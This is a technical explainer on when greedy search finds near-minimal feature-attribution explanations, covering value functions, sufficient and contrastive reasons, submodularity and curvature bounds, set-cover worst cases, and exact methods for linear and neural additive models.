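# When greedy feature attribution finds near-minimal explanations, and when it fails

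## What a small explanation is and how greedy search looks for one

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by pointing to parts of its input, called features, such as the income field in a loan application, a patch of an image, or a word in a prompt. Most of these methods give every feature a score, but people often want to know only which few features account for one prediction. A model with n features has 2^n possible sets of features, too many to try once n passes about thirty, so many tools use greedy search. They pick features one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves some score. Depending on how the features combine, the resulting set may be nearly as small as possible or several times larger than necessary.

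### Scoring a set of features

Comparing sets requires a number for each. A value function v assigns to every set S of features a score v(S) for how well S explains the prediction, for instance the probability that the model gives the same answer when only S is kept. The difficulty is that most models cannot run on part of an input. A classifier trained on ten measurements expects ten measurements, so whoever computes v(S) must put something in the empty places. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found some such step in 26 explanation methods and listed fourteen ways of carrying it out. Three of them cover most of what follows:

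- With a fixed baseline, the absent features take preset values, such as zero, or gray for a pixel. v(S) is the model's output on that one patched input.
- With independent sampling (also called marginal), the absent features take values from randomly drawn data points, whatever the kept features are. v(S) is the average output.
- With conditional sampling, the values come only from cases that agree with the input on S. v(S) is again the average output.

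The choice can greatly change a feature set's score. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs the first of its two features, f(x1, x2) = x1. Suppose both features are 0 or 1 with equal chance and always match in the data. The input is (1, 1), and only x2 is kept. A zero baseline changes the input to (0, 1), so the output is 0. Independent sampling sets x1 to 1 half the time, so the average output is 1/2. Conditional sampling uses only cases with x2 = 1, which all have x1 = 1, so the average is 1. The score of {x2} is therefore 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the method. Under conditional sampling, x2 explains the prediction perfectly even though the model never uses it.

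Researchers disagree about whether that last result is a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, think it is. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, then computed Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average gain in v over all the orders in which features could be added. With conditional sampling, the seven unused features also received credit. They warn that this could make a model appear to rely on an attribute it ignores in a fairness audit, and they prefer a baseline. Covert and colleagues disagree, arguing that conditional sampling is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accepts both kinds of sampling and rejects the fixed baseline. The dispute is over whether an explanation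 should describe the model's formula or the information that each feature carries about the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two sampling rules agree in general only when the features are independent of one another, so the choice between them usually matters with real data.

Each rule also has a practical weakness. Independent sampling produces impossible inputs, such as a person under 16 with a driver's license (*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, 2024). A fixed baseline favors features whose values are far from it. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) that if black stands for "absent", bright pixels look important and a dark dog may be left out of the explanation. They also found that two standard attribution methods with a zero baseline did well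 on tests that set features to values near zero, but much worse on tests that set them to 0.75, 1 or random values.

Conditional sampling can run short of data. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that if none of the input's exact values occurs elsewhere in the dataset, which is common with continuous measurements, fixing any single feature leaves only the input itself. Every feature would then count as a complete explanation on its own, which makes the method useless for finding a small explanation. Averaging over nearby cases helps, but the attributions then depend on how "nearby" is defined.

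### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

So far, v could be any score. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) work with two precisely defined kinds of explanation. Let f be a classifier, x the input and z any other input.

A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the prediction f(x) if fixing those features at their values in x is enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take from z. S is a contrastive reason if changing the features in S can change the prediction while all the other features keep their values from x.

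These strict versions are demanding. "Whatever values" includes combinations that never occur, and a strict sufficient reason can therefore swell until it is useless. The probabilistic versions draw z from a distribution D over inputs and set a threshold δ between 0 and 1:

- S is a δ-sufficient reason if Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.
- S is a δ-contrastive reason if Pr( f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z agrees with x outside S ) ≥ δ.

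Both probabilities use conditional sampling, so correlated features cause the same problem here. Setting δ = 1 recovers the strict sufficient reason if every input has nonzero probability. For contrastive reasons, the correspondence is weaker than Bassan and colleagues suggest. Their strict definition requires only one change that flips the prediction, which corresponds to any probability above zero, while δ = 1 would require practically every change to flip it.

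The contrastive score of S equals 1 minus the sufficiency score of the features outside S, because both scores condition on the same features and count opposite outcomes. In the strict case, S is a contrastive reason exactly when the remaining features are not a sufficient reason.

The explanations described so far are local, meaning that each concerns one input. A global explanation describes the whole model. A set S qualifies if the same probability, averaged over inputs x drawn from D, is at least δ. A global explanation lists features but not their values. For example, "this applicant's income settled the decision" is local, while "income and age usually settle this model's decisions" is global. The strict global version requires S to be sufficient for every possible input, so S must include every feature that can ever affect the model's decision.

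Whether the explanation is local or global, sufficient or contrastive, the probabilistic task is to find a set S with as few features as possible such that v(S) ≥ δ.

### Two meanings of "minimal"

"As few as possible" hides an ambiguity, which Bassan and colleagues illustrate with a function of three binary features:

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), at the input (1, 1, 1), where f = 1.

Holding x1 at 1 guarantees the output, so {x1} is a sufficient reason. Holding x2 and x3 at 1 guarantees it as well. Neither x2 nor x3 does so alone, which means that nothing can be dropped from {x2, x3}. Both sets are subset-minimal: no proper subset of either is still an explanation. Only {x1} is a minimum explanation, one with the fewest features of all. (The smallest contrastive reasons here are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, since turning the output to 0 means switching off x1 and breaking the AND.)

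A subset-minimal explanation can be arbitrarily larger than a minimum one. If we replace the pair x2 AND x3 with a conjunction of fifty features, those fifty form a subset-minimal explanation of a prediction that x1 alone explains. Explanations advertised as "minimal" in the subset sense can therefore be much larger than necessary. Users would normally want a minimum explanation or, failing that, a near-minimal one, whose size is at most a stated multiple of the minimum.

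### Greedy search, forward and backward

Forward greedy search builds a set up from nothing:

1. Start with S empty.
2. If v(S) ≥ δ, or no features are left, stop and return S.
3. Otherwise compute v(S + i) for every feature i outside S, add the feature with the highest value, and go back to step 2.

Backward greedy search cuts a set down from everything:

1. Start with S containing all features.
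2. Compute v(S − i) for every feature i in S.
3. If the highest of these values is at least δ, remove that feature and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return S.

Both searches follow Bassan and colleagues, whose pseudocode needs two small corrections to match their description of it. The backward loop must test the highest value of v(S − i), where the paper has the lowest, and the forward loop must add the feature that takes the score past δ before stopping.

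To choose 10 features out of 100, forward search scores 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 sets, while scoring every set of 10 would mean scoring roughly 17 trillion. Forward search is therefore feasible, though each score may itself be an average over many model runs.

On the three-feature function with δ = 1, forward search finds the minimum explanation in one step, because x1 is the only single feature that raises the score to 1. Backward search starts with a three-way tie, because the score stays at 1 after any one feature is removed. If it removes x2 or x3 first, it ends at {x1}. If it removes x1 first, it stops at {x2, x3}, which is subset-minimal but twice the size of the minimum.

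### Ranked lists as a single pass

Many people who use attribution scores sort the features by score and keep the top k instead of running a search. When the scores are single-feature gains, v({i}) − v(∅), this is equivalent to running only the first round of forward greedy search and using its gains to choose all k features, without recomputing them after adding the first feature.

Picking the top features from the first-round ranking can fail when features are redundant. Suppose a model outputs x1 + 0.4·x3, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, x2 is always a copy of x1, and x3 is independent of both. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.4. With conditional sampling, the empty set scores 0.7, and the first-round gains are 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0.2 for x3. The top two features are x1 and x2, which together score 1.2, the same as either alone. Forward greedy search takes x1 or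 x2 first and then rescores the rest. The other copy now adds nothing, so the search takes x3 and reaches the full 1.4. Ranking by Shapley values gives the same order as the first-round gains, because they split the shared credit into 0.25 each for x1 and x2 and give x3 0.2.

Backward search also has a one-pass version, which uses the leave-one-out score, the drop in v when a single feature is removed. Here the score is zero for both x1 and x2, because they are copies and either can replace the other. Deleting all the zero-scoring features at once removes both copies and leaves x3 and a score of 0.9. Backward greedy search deletes one copy and then rescores, at which point removing the other would lower v by 0.5.

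Hsieh and colleagues note that even with rescoring, plain forward search considers features one at a time, though two features that seem irrelevant separately may matter once both are included. They scored a set S by the size of the smallest change to the features outside S that flips the prediction, which avoids filling in values for removed features. Their variant of greedy search judges each candidate by its average contribution when it is added to the current set along with a random group of unchosen features. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, it scored 98.0 on their summary of this measure across set sizes, compared with 93.2 for the best of seven existing methods and 64.4 for a random ranking. Part of this lead is expected because the variant optimizes the measure being tested, but it also led on a standard insertion test that it does not directly optimize (270.8 against 228.6).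 These results show that the search finds better sets than the rankings do, but not how close its sets are to the smallest ones, because nobody computed those.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Whether single-feature gains are a good guide depends on how they change as the set grows. Four properties describe this:

- v is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it.
- v is submodular if it has diminishing returns: a feature adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.
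- v is supermodular if it has increasing returns: a feature adds no less to the larger set.
- v is modular if it is both, so that each feature adds a fixed amount whatever else is present and v(S) is a constant plus a sum of those amounts.

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates the last three with the price a person would pay for drinks in the morning. Coffee and tea are substitutes, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate prices. Milk and coffee are worth more together than that sum. Lemon and milk don't affect each other's price unless there is tea, which makes them substitutes because people don't want both in one cup. A function that combines all these patterns is neither submodular nor supermodular.

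There is a simple test. For a set S and two features i and j outside it, compute

v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S).

This is the interaction of i and j in the context S, what the two add together minus the sum of what each adds alone. If the interaction is never positive for any pair in any context, v is submodular. If it is never negative, v is supermodular, and if it is always zero, v is modular. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) proves that checking pairs is enough, because any larger set can be reached by adding one feature at a time and the inequalities for the single steps add up.

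The function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) is small enough to check in full. Let the features be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that conditional and independent sampling are the same, and let v be the sufficiency score. The table gives v in units of 1/32, so 32 means certainty. For example, if we keep only x2 = 1, the output stays 1 unless x1 and x3 are both 0, so v is 3/4, which appears in the table as 24.

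| Features kept | At input (1, 1, 1) | At input (0, 1, 1) | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| x1 | 32 | 8 | 26 |
| x2 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| x3 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| x1, x2 | 32 | 16 | 28 |
| x1, x3 | 32 | 16 | 28 |
| x2, x3 | 32 | 32 | 20 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Three features make three pairs, each in two contexts, hence six interactions:

| Pair | Already kept | At (1, 1, 1) | At (0, 1, 1) | Whole model |
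|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | none | −4 | +4 | +1 |
| x1 and x2 | x3 | −8 | +8 | +2 |
| x1 and x3 | none | −4 | +4 | +1 |
| x1 and x3 | x2 | −8 | +8 | +2 |
| x2 and x3 | none | +4 | +4 | +1 |
| x2 and x3 | x1 | 0 | +8 | +2 |

At (1, 1, 1) the score is monotone, but the interactions have mixed signs. x1 is a substitute for either of the others, while x2 and x3 depend on each other, so v is neither submodular nor supermodular. At (0, 1, 1) the model also outputs 1, but every interaction is positive, so v is supermodular. It is no longer monotone, because fixing x1 at 0 removes the easiest way of getting a 1 and drops the score from 20 to 8. Averaged over the whole model, v is both monotone and supermodular. The global contrastive score of the same function is submodular, because taking the set's complement and subtracting from 1 reverses every sign in the last column.

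Monotonicity and diminishing returns are thus separate properties, though some papers treat them as one. *Online MinCut* (2020) points out that if the definition of submodular also allows the added feature to already be in the larger set, then v must be monotone as well.

Monotonicity matters most to backward search, which stops when removing any single remaining feature would drop the score below δ. If v is monotone, removing more features cannot raise the score, so removing any group would also leave it below δ, and the result is subset-minimal. Without monotonicity, a smaller subset of the result might still reach δ.

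For forward search, the signs of the interactions matter more. If none is positive, a group of features never adds more than the sum of its members' separate gains, so forward search does not overlook a valuable group when those gains are all small. This is why the classical approximation guarantees for greedy search assume diminishing returns. If some interactions are positive, two features can add a lot together even when each adds nothing by itself. Checking every sign is rarely possible, since twenty features already give about 50 million interactions. A single positive interaction shows that v is not submodular, but finding none in a sample does not prove that v is submodular.

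## What greedy search guarantees and what each guarantee requires

Forward greedy search has two kinds of guarantee. The first says that k features chosen greedily reach at least some fraction of the best score that any k features could reach. The second puts an upper limit on the number of features greedy search needs to reach a target score. The first is better known, but only the second can show that an explanation is near-minimal.

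Both kinds measure scores relative to the empty set's score, v(∅). If v(∅) is above zero, the formulas below apply only after it is subtracted from every score and from the target.

### A guarantee on the score

Let v be monotone and submodular, and let OPT be the highest score of any k features. After k picks, greedy search has a score of at least

[1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · OPT, which is always more than (1 − 1/e) · OPT ≈ 0.632 · OPT.

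*Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) credits this classic result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, who published it in 1978. The guaranteed fraction is 1 for one feature, 0.75 for two and 0.672 for five, and it falls toward 0.632 as the number of features, k, grows.

More computation can raise the guaranteed fraction. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) studies a variant that tries every possible set of q starting features and completes each one greedily. With k = 5 and q = 1, this raises the guarantee from 0.672 to 0.747 but takes roughly n times as much computation. The paper proves that no algorithm with a comparable number of computations can guarantee more. Bilmes adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on 1 − 1/e in general, unless P = NP.

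None of this limits the size of an explanation. Suppose the target is 0.9 and the best five features reach exactly that. Greedy search is then guaranteed to score at least 0.605 with its first five features, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many more it needs to reach 0.9.

### A guarantee on the number of features

Wolsey (1982), in *An analysis of the greedy algorithm for the submodular set covering problem*, answered it. Let v again be monotone and submodular, and let k* be the size of the smallest set that reaches the target δ. If greedy search stops after m features, and S' is its set just before the last pick, then

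m ≤ (1 + ln K) · k*, where K = δ / (δ − v(S')).

K is the ratio of the full target to the shortfall that remained before the last pick. If greedy search was still far from the target at that point, K is small and the result is close to the minimum. If it was very close, K is large and the bound is loose. Anyone can compute K after a run without knowing k*, the size of the minimum explanation, and m / (1 + ln K) is then a lower limit on k*.

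Wolsey's theorem allows two other values for K, and the smallest of the three gives the best bound. One is the largest gain in the first round divided by the gain of the last pick. The other is the largest factor by which any feature's gain shrinks during the search, excluding gains that have dropped to zero. In both, a gain that overshoots the target counts only up to the target. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (2022) restates the theorem without this cap, but the bound can then be lower than the number of features greedy search uses, because the last feature's surplus counts as progress.

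If v takes only whole-number values, the factor simplifies to H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or roughly 0.58 + ln d, where d is the largest gain of any single feature. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization* calls this the most satisfactory of Wolsey's bounds and describes those for other scores as not fully satisfying.

A small example from *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* shows why. An item has three candidate labels, more than one of which may be correct, and v(S) is the probability that S contains a correct one. Alone, the labels score 0.65, 0.5 and 0.4. The second and third are never correct together, so as a pair they reach the target of 0.9. Greedy search takes the first label, then the second for a total of 0.85, and then needs the third as well, although two labels would suffice. The three values of K are 18, 13 and 8. Even the smallest K gives a bound of six labels,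 which is correct but uninformative because only three labels exist.

### Scores with roughly diminishing returns

Many explanation scores are not submodular. To cover some of them, Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio γ while studying feature selection for regression. Take any set A and any group B of features outside it. Add up what each member of B would contribute to A by itself, and divide by what the whole group contributes together:

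γ = the minimum over all A and B of [ Σ over i in B of ( v(A + i) − v(A) ) ] / [ v(A ∪ B) − v(A) ],

where 0/0 counts as 1. For a monotone v, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when v is submodular. A score with γ above zero is weakly submodular.

For example, take the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3). Adding x2 or x3 alone to the empty set raises its whole-model score v by 1/32, while adding both raises it by 3/32. The two separate gains sum to 2/3 of the joint gain, and no other choice of A and B gives a lower ratio, so γ = 2/3. If two features add nothing separately but something together, γ is 0.

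An argument that Das and Kempe used for regression extends both guarantees to weakly submodular scores. Let S* be a minimum explanation, with k* features and a score of at least δ. Let S be the greedy set at some point in the search, and call δ − v(S) the shortfall.

1. Adding all of S* to S would give a score of at least v(S*), because v is monotone. The features of S* that are missing from S would therefore close the whole shortfall together.
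2. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of those missing features add up to at least γ times the shortfall.
3. There are at most k* of them, so at least one has a gain of γ/k* times the shortfall or more.
4. Greedy search picks the feature with the largest gain, so its next pick closes at least that much.

Each pick thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ/k* of the previous shortfall. After m picks, the shortfall is at most

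(1 − γ/k*)^m · δ ≤ e^(−γm/k*) · δ.

For the guarantee on the score, we replace δ by the best score of any k features, k* by k, and stop after k picks. What remains is at most e^(−γ) of the best score, so greedy search has reached at least 1 − e^(−γ) of it. For the guarantee on size, we ask when the shortfall falls to some tolerance η. This happens after at most

(k*/γ) · ln(δ/η)

picks, rounded up. The table shows both for a minimum explanation of five features, a target of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01.

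| γ | Share of the best score, same number of features | Features needed to reach 0.89, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 225 |

For an image with 50 regions, a guarantee that 45 are enough is nearly useless, even though γ = 0.5 seems like a mild departure from diminishing returns. Replacing the exponential with the exact factor 1 − γ/k* only lowers the bounds from 23 to 21 and from 45 to 43. A high starting score helps a little more. If the empty set already scores 0.5, the remaining distance is 0.4, and the bounds in the table drop to 19 and 37.

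The guarantee needs a tolerance because the argument shows only that the shortfall shrinks by a fraction at each step, which never brings it to zero. When v is a share of N sampled cases, though, it changes in steps of 1/N, so a shortfall smaller than 1/N must be zero. With 1,000 cases and γ = 1, the bound for reaching 0.9 with no tolerance is 35 features.

*Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that, for any fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm that learns about v only by querying the scores of sets can improve on greedy search's score guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ).

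γ is hard to compute in practice because its definition takes a minimum over every pair of sets, and 50 features have about 3^50 such pairs. The proof needs only the pairs in which A is a set that greedy search has visited and B has at most k* members. Das and Kempe define γ with such limits, and Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, use a version that depends on the greedy run and is never smaller than the full γ, though it may be larger. Even with these limits, there are too many sets B to check when k* is large. Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, point out that a single extra feature can change γ drastically. They assume a positive γ for Streak, a greedy method that reads each feature only once.

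These guarantees also assume exact scores, while most explanation tools estimate v from a limited number of model runs. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) summarizes a result by Horel and Singer for a submodular score known only to within a factor of 1 ± ε. If ε is small compared with 1/k, greedy search keeps almost all of the 1 − 1/e guarantee. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/k as k grows, no constant fraction of the best score is guaranteed. For k = 10, keeping most of the guarantee would require errors well below 10 percent on every set.

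### A case where greedy search needs many more features

Greedy search on a submodular score can return an explanation larger than any constant multiple of the minimum, such as twice its size, so the logarithm in the size bounds is not just the result of a crude proof. The standard counterexamples come from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every element of a collection. Set cover is a special case of finding a minimum explanation, in which each set is a feature and v is the share of elements covered, which is monotone and submodular.

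Take 14 elements in two rows of seven. The available sets are the two rows themselves and three others:

- a set of 8, with four elements from each row;
- a set of 4, with two further elements from each row;
- a set of 2, with the last element of each row.

The two rows together cover every element. Greedy search first picks the set of 8, which covers one more element than either row. Three elements then remain uncovered in each row, so it picks the set of 4, which adds 4 elements where a row would add 3. One element then remains in each row, so it picks the set of 2, which adds 2 elements where a row would add 1. Greedy search uses three sets where two suffice, even though each pick added the most uncovered elements of any available set.

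The construction works at any size. With 2(2^m − 1) elements, two rows of 2^m − 1 suffice, while greedy search takes m sets, of sizes 2^m, 2^(m−1) and so on down to 2. For m = 10, greedy search uses ten sets instead of two to cover 2,046 elements. The ratio m/2 grows by one half each time the number of elements roughly doubles, so no constant factor can bound it for all submodular scores.

This instance also shows the difference between the two guarantees. After two picks, greedy search has covered 1,536 of the 2,046 elements, or 75.1 percent of what the best two sets cover, just above the 75 percent that the guarantee on the score promises for k = 2. It then needs eight more sets to cover the remaining quarter. An explanation can therefore meet the guarantee on the score for its size and still be five times as large as necessary when it reaches the target.

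Greedy search does slightly worse on other instances. *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) gives Slavík's bounds. For n elements, greedy search never uses more than ln n − ln ln n + 0.78 times the minimum number of sets, and for every n it uses more than ln n − ln ln n − 0.31 times the minimum on some instance. At n = 2,046, the worst-case ratio is therefore between 5.3 and 6.4.

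The whole-number version of Wolsey's theorem gives a factor of H(d), where d is the size of the largest set. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) contains a machine-checked proof of this bound for set cover. In the 14-element case, H(8) is 2.72, so the theorem guarantees at most five sets, and greedy search uses three. UC Riverside's *Set Cover (unweighted version)* gets a similar bound from the shrinking argument above. After k* · ln n picks, rounded up, fewer than one element remains uncovered, so the cover is complete.

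algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm* cites a hardness result that matches greedy search's logarithmic guarantee. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm. Set cover is a special case of finding minimum explanations under monotone submodular scores, so the same limit applies to the general problem. Guaranteeing a constant factor requires a further property of the model or the data, such as a limit on how many cases the score counts. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* gives two such properties for its label problem. Greedy search is exactly optimal there if the labels are correct independently of one another, or if the possible sets of correct labels are always nested or disjoint.

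### Curvature

The worst cases above depend on features whose value collapses as the set grows. A row in the 14-element example is worth 7 at the start and nothing at the end. Curvature measures this change. For a monotone submodular v, Conforti and Cornuéjols defined it in *Submodular set functions, matroids and the greedy algorithm* (1984) as

c = 1 − the minimum over features i of [ v(N) − v(N − i) ] / [ v({i}) − v(∅) ],

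where N is the set of all features, and features that add nothing to the empty set are left out. The fraction divides what a feature adds last by what it adds first. If v is modular, c = 0. If some feature becomes worthless once all the others are present, c = 1. Greedy search with k features reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best score, which is 0.632 at c = 1, 0.787 at c = 0.5, and close to 1 when c is close to 0.

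Curvature is more useful for supermodular scores, where submodular guarantees don't apply at all. Under increasing returns, a feature adds least when it comes first and most when it comes last, so Bai and Bilmes turn the fraction over:

κ = 1 − the minimum over features i of [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] / [ v(N) − v(N − i) ].

Greedy search provably reaches at least 1 − κ of the best score for any k, and provably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The guarantee disappears at κ = 1, which happens whenever even one feature is worthless alone but useful with the others.

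κ is much easier to compute than γ. It requires two scores per feature plus those of the empty and full sets, or 102 scores for 50 features, whereas Bai and Bilmes show that γ is hard to compute from scores alone. Curvature also gives a bound on size. A feature's gain is smallest when it is added first and largest when it is added last, so every ratio in the definition of γ is at least 1 − κ. Substituting 1 − κ for γ in the earlier formula shows that (k*/(1 − κ)) · ln(δ/η) features are enough.

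The drawback is a weaker bound. In the whole-model score of x1 OR (x2 AND x3), x1 adds 9/32 if added first and 12/32 if added last, while x2 and x3 each add 1/32 if added first and 4/32 if added last. The lowest ratio of first gain to last gain is 1/4, so κ = 0.75 and the guarantee is 25 percent of the best score. Bian and colleagues prove that greedy search on a supermodular score reaches at least a fraction γ of the best score, which is 67 percent here. In this example, greedy search finds the best set of every size.

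The submodular and supermodular forms of curvature are easy to mix up. Bassan and colleagues use a curvature bound for whole-model sufficient reasons, whose score is supermodular when the features are independent, but they print the submodular formula. For a supermodular score, that formula gives zero or a negative number however strongly the features depend on one another, so the bound needs κ, the supermodular curvature.

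Scores with both substitutes and complements are harder. If v is the sum of a monotone submodular part with curvature c and a monotone supermodular part with curvature κ, Bai and Bilmes prove that greedy search achieves at least a fraction (1 − e^(−(1−κ)c))/c of the optimal score. With c = 1 and κ = 0.5, that fraction is 0.393. Using this result requires knowing the two parts separately, and some monotone functions cannot be split this way.

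### When adding a feature can lower the score

Every guarantee so far requires v to be monotone. The first step of the derivation used monotonicity to show that the greedy set combined with the minimum explanation S* scores at least v(S*). Diminishing returns alone do not ensure this.

Suppose ten features are worth 1 each and their values add up, but any set containing an eleventh feature scores exactly 2. This v is submodular because enlarging a set never increases what another feature adds to it. Greedy search takes the eleventh feature first, and after that nothing can raise the score. After ten picks it scores 2, while the ten ordinary features score 10. Greedy search therefore achieves only 0.2 of that score, far below 0.632, and more ordinary features would make the fraction as small as we like. The guarantee on size also fails for a target of 10, because greedy search never reaches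 it.

Fixing a feature can lower the explanation score for a single prediction. For example, fixing x1 lowers the score for x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (0, 1, 1). The separate gains of the three features add up to −1/8, while their joint gain is 3/8, so γ is negative and the bounds that depend on it guarantee nothing. Bassan and colleagues prove that backward search also loses its guarantee of a subset-minimal result on such scores.

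Some guarantees on the score hold even when v is not monotone, provided it is submodular and does not fall too steeply. *Greedy Maximization of Functions with Bounded Curvature under Partition Matroid Constraints* (2018) extends the curvature bound (1 − e^(−c))/c to such functions. Their curvature can exceed 1, which means that a feature that raises the score when added early may lower it when added later. The guaranteed fraction is still one half at a curvature of 1.59 and drops to 1/e, about 0.37, at 2.49. Other algorithms do not need a limit on curvature. As of 2017, according to Elenberg and colleagues, the best known guarantees for nonnegative submodular functions were 1/e for a deterministic method with a fixed number of features and 0.385 for a randomized one. All these guarantees apply to the score at a given size and do not limit the size of an explanation.

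A proof for one score also does not carry over to a similar score. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) prove the 1 − e^(−γ) bound for choosing parts of a language model, assuming that a raw score is monotone and weakly submodular. Their search instead maximizes a normalized score that penalizes overshooting, and some of the gains they measured in it were negative. They state that the bound therefore does not cover the sets their method finds.

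## Linear, additive and monotone models, where greedy search can be exact

The guarantees so far limit how much larger than the minimum a greedy explanation can be. For some models, greedy search finds the minimum exactly. The clearest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

### Linear classifiers

Suppose a classifier has five features that are each 0 or 1, with weights 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and outputs yes if the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at least 9. When all five features are 1, the total is 16 and the output is yes. In the worst case, all features outside a set S switch to 0, so S is a strict sufficient reason if its own weights add up to at least 9. That sum is a good score for S, and it is modular.

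Forward greedy search adds x1, which brings the score to 6, then x2, which brings it to 10, and stops. {x1, x2} is a minimum explanation because no single weight reaches 9. Backward greedy search removes x5, x4 and x3 and ends with the same set.

Many tools ignore the score and delete features in an arbitrary order, testing only whether S is still sufficient. Suppose such a tool tries x1 first. The other weights add up to 10, which is enough, so it deletes x1. It then tries x5, which leaves 9, so it deletes x5 too. It can't delete anything more, so it returns {x2, x3, x4}, which is subset-minimal but has three features instead of two. The yes-or-no test can't show which feature to delete first, because at the start any one of the five can be deleted.

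An exchange argument shows that greedy search finds a minimum explanation for every linear classifier. The slack is the distance between the total and the threshold, and a feature's loss is the most it can push the total toward the threshold once it is free to change. S is sufficient exactly when the losses of the features outside S add up to no more than the slack. Suppose a minimum explanation contains feature j but not feature i, which has a larger loss. Swapping them keeps the size the same and lowers the total loss outside the set, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating such swaps leads to the k* features with the largest losses, so adding features in order of loss, largest first, until the set is sufficient gives a minimum explanation.

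Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove this for real-valued features with fixed bounds and for categorical features. The result also covers naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature, because the logarithms of those probabilities add up. In their example, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from their opinions of four radio stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3, dislikes 2 and 4, and is classified as young with a slack of 2.56. The four losses are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Keeping the first two features fixed leaves a total loss of 2.49 from the others, just under the slack, so the answers on stations 1 and 2 are enough to guarantee the prediction. Station 3 has no loss because liking it already counts toward "old".

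The argument requires that losses add up and that each feature can reach its worst value whatever values the others take, but the model does not have to be linear.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. A feature's effect can follow any curve, but it never depends on the other features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this to find minimum sufficient reasons, where the prediction has to hold for every input within a chosen distance of x. They assume a complete verifier, a program that can either prove that a network's output stays above a given value over a range of inputs or establish that it does not. Their method has two stages:

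1. For each feature, the verifier brackets the lowest output of that feature's network over the allowed range. It keeps halving the brackets until they no longer overlap, which ranks the features by loss.
2. A binary search over the ranking finds the smallest number of top features that the verifier confirms as sufficient.

The second stage needs only about log n checks of the full model, while exhaustive search would need up to 2^n. The paper's definition allows neighborhoods of several shapes, but the exchange argument holds only for a box, in which each feature has its own interval. In a round neighborhood, a single limit applies to the features' combined change, so a feature's loss depends on how much the others have changed.

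The experiments show how much larger an explanation can be when features are deleted in a poor order. The table gives the average number of features in the minimum explanation and in the subset-minimal explanations that the usual deletion method found.

| Dataset | Minimum | Deletion in lexicographic order | Deletion ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 | 16.27 |
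| Credit | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.82 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 15.60 | 9.45 |

Ordering features by sensitivity gave explanations of nearly minimum size on the Credit data but did not help on the Breast Cancer data, where the explanations were four times larger than necessary. The exact method was also faster on these two datasets, but on HELOC it averaged 318 seconds, compared with 146 and 250 for the deletion methods.

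The verifier matters as much as the ranking. When the researchers replaced each verification with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the explanations shrank to 2.67 features on Credit and 3.04 on HELOC. They were smaller than the minimum only because most of them were not sufficient. The verifier confirmed just 31 percent of them on Credit and 25 percent on HELOC.

### Monotone networks

A monotone model's output never falls when an input rises. (Earlier sections used "monotone" to describe the score of a feature set, not the model.) Checking whether a feature set S is sufficient for a "yes" answer takes one run of the model, with every other feature set to its lowest value. Deleting features one at a time therefore finds a subset-minimal explanation quickly, and *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives polynomial-time algorithms for this.

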